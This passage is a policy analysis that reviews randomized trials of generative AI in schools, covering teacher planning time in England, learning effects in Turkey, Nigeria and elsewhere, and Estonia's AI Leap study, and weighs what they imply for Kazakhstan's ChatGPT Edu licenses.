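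*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial, which involved 259 science teachers from 68 schools in the summer term of 2024. The researchers asked teachers in one group of schools to plan lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13 with ChatGPT and gave them an online guide. The other group avoided all generative AI. In the second half of the ten-week trial, the ChatGPT group spent 25.3 fewer minutes a week preparing these lessons than the other group.

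An expert panel reviewed a sample of lesson materials without knowing which group had made them, and found no evidence of a difference in quality. Teachers mostly used ChatGPT to write quiz questions or find ideas for activities, and they used it less often as the trial went on. Most used it for only some of their classes, so a teacher who used it for every class might save more time.

The second trial tested Aila, a free lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes teaching materials. The trial ran for ten weeks in autumn 2025 with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. The comparison group could use any AI tool except Aila. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials to be no worse than the comparison group's.

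| Trial | What the comparison group could use | Preparation time with the tool | Preparation time without it | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | No generative AI | 56 minutes | 82 minutes | 25 minutes (31%) |
| Aila, 2025 | Other AI tools | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes | 49 minutes (24%) |

The Aila saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used the tool. They used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and the teacher would have to save almost half an hour on each to account for the saving.

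This is possible, because Aila plans lessons from scratch, and those lessons take the longest to plan. But teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, which may have influenced what they wrote. The foundation has high confidence in the result, and teachers who used Aila more saved more time.

Of the two English trials, the Aila trial has the more realistic comparison group for Kazakhstan. Almost half of the teachers in the 2026 Kazakh survey already planned lessons with AI, so many license holders would otherwise use a free chatbot. The benefit of the license is the additional time ChatGPT Edu saves compared with a free chatbot. Neither trial measured this, because both tested free tools.

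The 2024 trial, run by the research foundation NFER, also asked teachers to use an old model, ChatGPT 3.5. Teachers in Kazakhstan have much better models, which should leave them fewer factual errors to correct. But the teachers in England worked in English, which these models handle best, and drafts in Kazakh may need more editing. The time saving in Kazakhstan could therefore be larger or smaller than in England, and it may differ between Kazakh- and Russian-language schools.

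New teachers and those less confident in their subject benefited most from Aila. If the same is true of ChatGPT Edu, it may help more in a small village school, where one person may have to teach several subjects, than in a city school with a specialist for each.

The total saving depends on how many people use their accounts. If each of the 44,000 educators active in the first month saved 25 to 49 minutes a week, they would save about 19,000 to 36,000 hours a week in total, or 7 to 13 minutes for each of the 165,000 licenses. Use declined during both English trials, so Kazakhstan cannot assume that the number of active educators will grow without further support.

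Both trials measured lesson preparation rather than administration, so they offer little support for official forecasts that AI will cut administrative work in the rural pilot by 30% or 40%. ChatGPT can draft a report to the education department, but it saves less time if the teacher must still collect the numbers and type them into another system.

### Savings that teachers estimate themselves

Teachers' estimates of the time they save can be much higher than the savings found in trials. About 60 teachers who tried Aila early reported saving around three and a half hours a week, according to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*. The later trial found a saving of less than a quarter of that. Early testers are often enthusiasts, and it is hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without the tool. For the same reasons, OpenAI's survey of university educators in Slovakia,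 which reported savings of five hours a week, is weak evidence of what teachers in Kazakhstan would save.

Teachers in India spent an average of two hours less a week on lesson planning after they started using an AI assistant, according to *Shiksha Copilot* (2025). They had previously written plans by hand in a required format, so the time they saved is closer to the cut in paperwork that Kazakhstan has promised. But the study compared the same teachers before and after, with no comparison group, so other changes over the period may have contributed.

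The Indian results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. If the changes followed a bell curve, about three in ten teachers spent more time planning than before.

Saving time on one task does not necessarily shorten the working week. In a YouGov survey of 1,033 teachers in June 2026, half said AI had reduced their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). One in ten said AI had increased their workload. In the 2024 ChatGPT trial, many teachers spent the time they saved on other planning and teaching tasks.

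The next trial in England will test the effect of training rather than access. Some college departments will receive a short guide to Microsoft's Copilot between February and May 2027, and the rest will get it afterwards, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. Kazakhstan could evaluate its next training course in the same way.

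### What an effect size means

Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations (SD) so that they can compare results from tests with different scales. Suppose pupils average 60 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 15, so that about two-thirds score between 45 and 75. An effect of 0.2 SD is 3 marks, which would move a pupil ranked in the middle of 100 past about 8 others.

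That is a good result for an educational program. The median effect in a review of 747 randomized trials was 0.10 SD, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Structured tutoring by people averages about 0.29 SD but costs far more than a chatbot.

The best evidence of learning comes from tests that pupils take without AI, because a pupil using a chatbot can hand in excellent work and learn nothing from it.

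### Answers or hints: the Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; journal version 2025) demonstrated this difference with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils practiced mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT-style chatbot, a tutoring version, or no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the tutoring version gave hints designed by teachers instead of complete solutions.

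During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and those with the tutor did 127% better. The researchers then gave everyone a test without the chatbots. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI.

The researchers concluded that pupils had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor largely prevented the harm but did not improve learning. Its users scored about the same on the test as pupils who had practiced alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Knowledge at Wharton reported that pupils who used AI also overestimated what they had learned, so they may not notice the problem.

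This result has little direct bearing on Kazakhstan's licenses, which go to educators, but it applies to the free chatbots that pupils use at home. Newer models won't necessarily make these chatbots safer, because pupils may copy even more from a model that solves more homework problems correctly.

The trial also suggests that teachers could use their ChatGPT Edu accounts to write three increasingly detailed hints for each homework problem, check them, and hand them out on paper. Pupils would then get help that doesn't give away the answer, although the trial did not test hints on paper.

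### After-school English in Nigeria

The World Bank had more encouraging results in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 from nine public schools volunteered for after-school English lessons, and a lottery decided who could attend. The program offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers provided an opening prompt and kept the conversations on topic.

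*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations (SD) in English and 0.31 SD on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and AI. The gain on the schools' own English exam, which covered the entire year, was 0.21 SD.

Pupils who won the lottery had up to 18 extra hours of English with the chatbot and a teacher in the room, while those who lost received no extra lessons. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the extra time. Separating them would have required a comparison group that spent the same hours with a teacher and a textbook.

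Many pupils also missed the final test. Only 64% of lottery winners and 50% of losers took it. If weaker pupils in one group were more likely to stay away, the comparison would be unfair. The researchers estimated how much this could matter and still found a positive effect. But without the largest school, the gain on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. Another World Bank team reproduced the calculations in December 2025 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*). This makes an arithmetic mistake unlikely but does not correct for the missing pupils.

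The researchers equated the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That comparison depends on how much pupils normally learn in a year. Where they learn more, the same gain equals less schooling, so the figure does not apply to Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan could most naturally try the Nigerian approach in an after-school English club, where the teacher could run the chatbot on a shared screen and its weaknesses in Kazakh would matter less. But in Nigeria, pupils who were already stronger or came from better-off homes gained more. Without extra help for the others, such a club could widen the gaps that Kazakhstan hopes to close.

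### Trials published in 2026

An experiment with 211 undergraduates at an American college helps explain why results differ so much. Contractor and Reyes gave the students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other students. A week later it was still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though that result was less certain.

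Most students who used AI asked it to explain things, and they kept their advantage on the test. Those who had it write for them submitted much better essays at first, but a week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of the comparison group. The students chose how to use AI, so differences between them may explain part of this pattern. The group that had AI write for them was also tiny, probably fewer than ten people.

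Three other studies tested tools made for teaching:

- Instructors at 19 universities designed AI tools for their own courses. Students in those classes gained 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, according to *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026).
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) covers pupils revising for GCSE science, a set of exams that English pupils take at about 16. Those who used the AI tutoring platform Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised as usual, but 31% of the 929 pupils did not take the final test.
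- In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. The researchers counted differences of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, which is more than twice the median effect of an educational program. One kind of tutor could still be noticeably better.

| Study | Effect on learning | 95% confidence interval | Others a middle-ranked learner would overtake, out of 100 |
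|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English test | 0.24 SD | 0.10 to 0.37 | 9 |
| Contractor and Reyes, test after a week | 0.21 SD | Includes zero | 8 |
| 19 universities | 0.32 SD | 0.06 to 0.59 | 13 |
| GCSE science | 0.33 SD | 0.18 to 0.48 | 13 |
| Average of 14 earlier studies | 0.19 SD | 0.08 to 0.29 | 8 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the 19 universities, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The average in the last row comes from Contractor and Reyes, who left out their own experiment.

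These results support well-designed AI tutoring, and they are more relevant to Kazakhstan's National AI Education Platform than to its ChatGPT Edu licenses. The match with the platform is still imperfect because the learners in these trials were teenagers and adults, while the rural pilot started with fourth-graders.

Most trials also control how people use AI. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) contrasts this with making AI available and letting people decide how to use it. Kazakhstan lets its educators decide, and they may use their accounts every day or never, so the average benefit per license could be well below the effects in the table.

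*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference between model versions in their effect on learning, even though GPT-4 reasons much better than GPT-3.5. This may be because ordinary coursework rarely needs the extra ability. Today's models are far stronger than either, and their greater accuracy may matter more in Kazakh, where the older models were weak.

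### Estonia's national study

Estonia gives pupils their own access and is studying the results nationwide. Its AI Leap program started in September 2025. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out plans to include 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers in the first year. Another 38,000 pupils, from vocational schools and the new grade 10, were to join in September 2026.

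The state pays half the cost and private companies pay the other half, according to Fintech Baltic. In a presentation, AI Leap's chief executive, Ivo Visak, reported over €1 million in private support from more than 30 backers (Visak, 2026). In Kazakhstan, one company pays for all the licenses.

The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out how and under what conditions the chatbot affects learning. The researchers combine standardized tests with pupils' chat logs and track motivation, persistence and study habits, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The logs should help them distinguish pupils who ask for explanations from those who ask for answers.

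OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that the study would measure effects on 20,000 students over time, but Visak put the number at over 9,000. The larger figure matches the planned number of pupils in the program's first year, and the smaller one may include only those who joined the study. Researchers expected the first findings later in 2026, according to ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*. None appear to have been made public by early December.

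Estonia has so far published figures on use. The share of teachers who had activated their accounts rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, and the number using them each week grew from 1,456 to 3,523, Apolitical reported. This is encouraging because use fell during both English trials. The same two figures for Kazakhstan would be useful.

OpenAI is involved in the study of its own product, and it developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with Tartu and Stanford, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time*. The company can provide data that outside researchers could not easily obtain. Because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results, the findings will be more credible if the universities publish their analysis plan in advance and the company cannot delay or block publication.

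OpenAI has promised to share the findings publicly, and it has released mixed results before. In its randomized trial with over 300 college students, those who used study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students without AI, but results varied by subject, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Estonia's education ministry also commissioned a separate assessment of the program's long-term effects from the universities of Tallinn and Tartu, according to a presentation by Visak (2025).

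The Estonian results will matter most to Kazakhstan if it decides to give older pupils accounts. Estonian, like Kazakh, has far fewer speakers than English and adds many endings to its words, so the study may also show how well a chatbot can teach in such a language. The Institute of the Estonian Language has started testing models on Estonian language and culture, and AI Leap plans to add tests on school subjects.

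### When only the teacher uses AI

Most of Kazakhstan's licenses can improve learning only indirectly, through better teaching. The evidence for this route is much thinner.

The closest match is *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026), an American study of Colleague AI, an assistant for teachers. It found that three hours of use by a teacher was associated with reading scores about 0.025 SD higher by the middle of the school year, enough to move a pupil ranked in the middle of 100 up one place. Teachers chose whether to use the assistant, so even this small difference may be due to the kind of teacher who tries new tools rather than to the assistant.

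*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of students had lessons planned by ChatGPT and another had lessons planned by teachers. The groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective, but the result doesn't establish this, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference in either direction.

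Pupils could also benefit from the time that teachers save. In 49 minutes a week, a teacher could write two-minute comments on 24 essays. But the English trials did not measure whether pupils learned more, and teachers might reasonably use the time to go home earlier, which would fulfill the promise made to them without affecting test scores.

Indirect effects are likely to be small, so a trial would need many schools to detect them. If differences between schools account for 20% of the variation in scores and 50 pupils per school take the test, a trial would need about 170 schools to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD), and about 2,700 schools to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Using pupils' earlier scores could reduce both numbers considerably. Few countries could run the larger trial, but Kazakhstan has over 8,000 schools and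 planned to distribute another 100,000 licenses.
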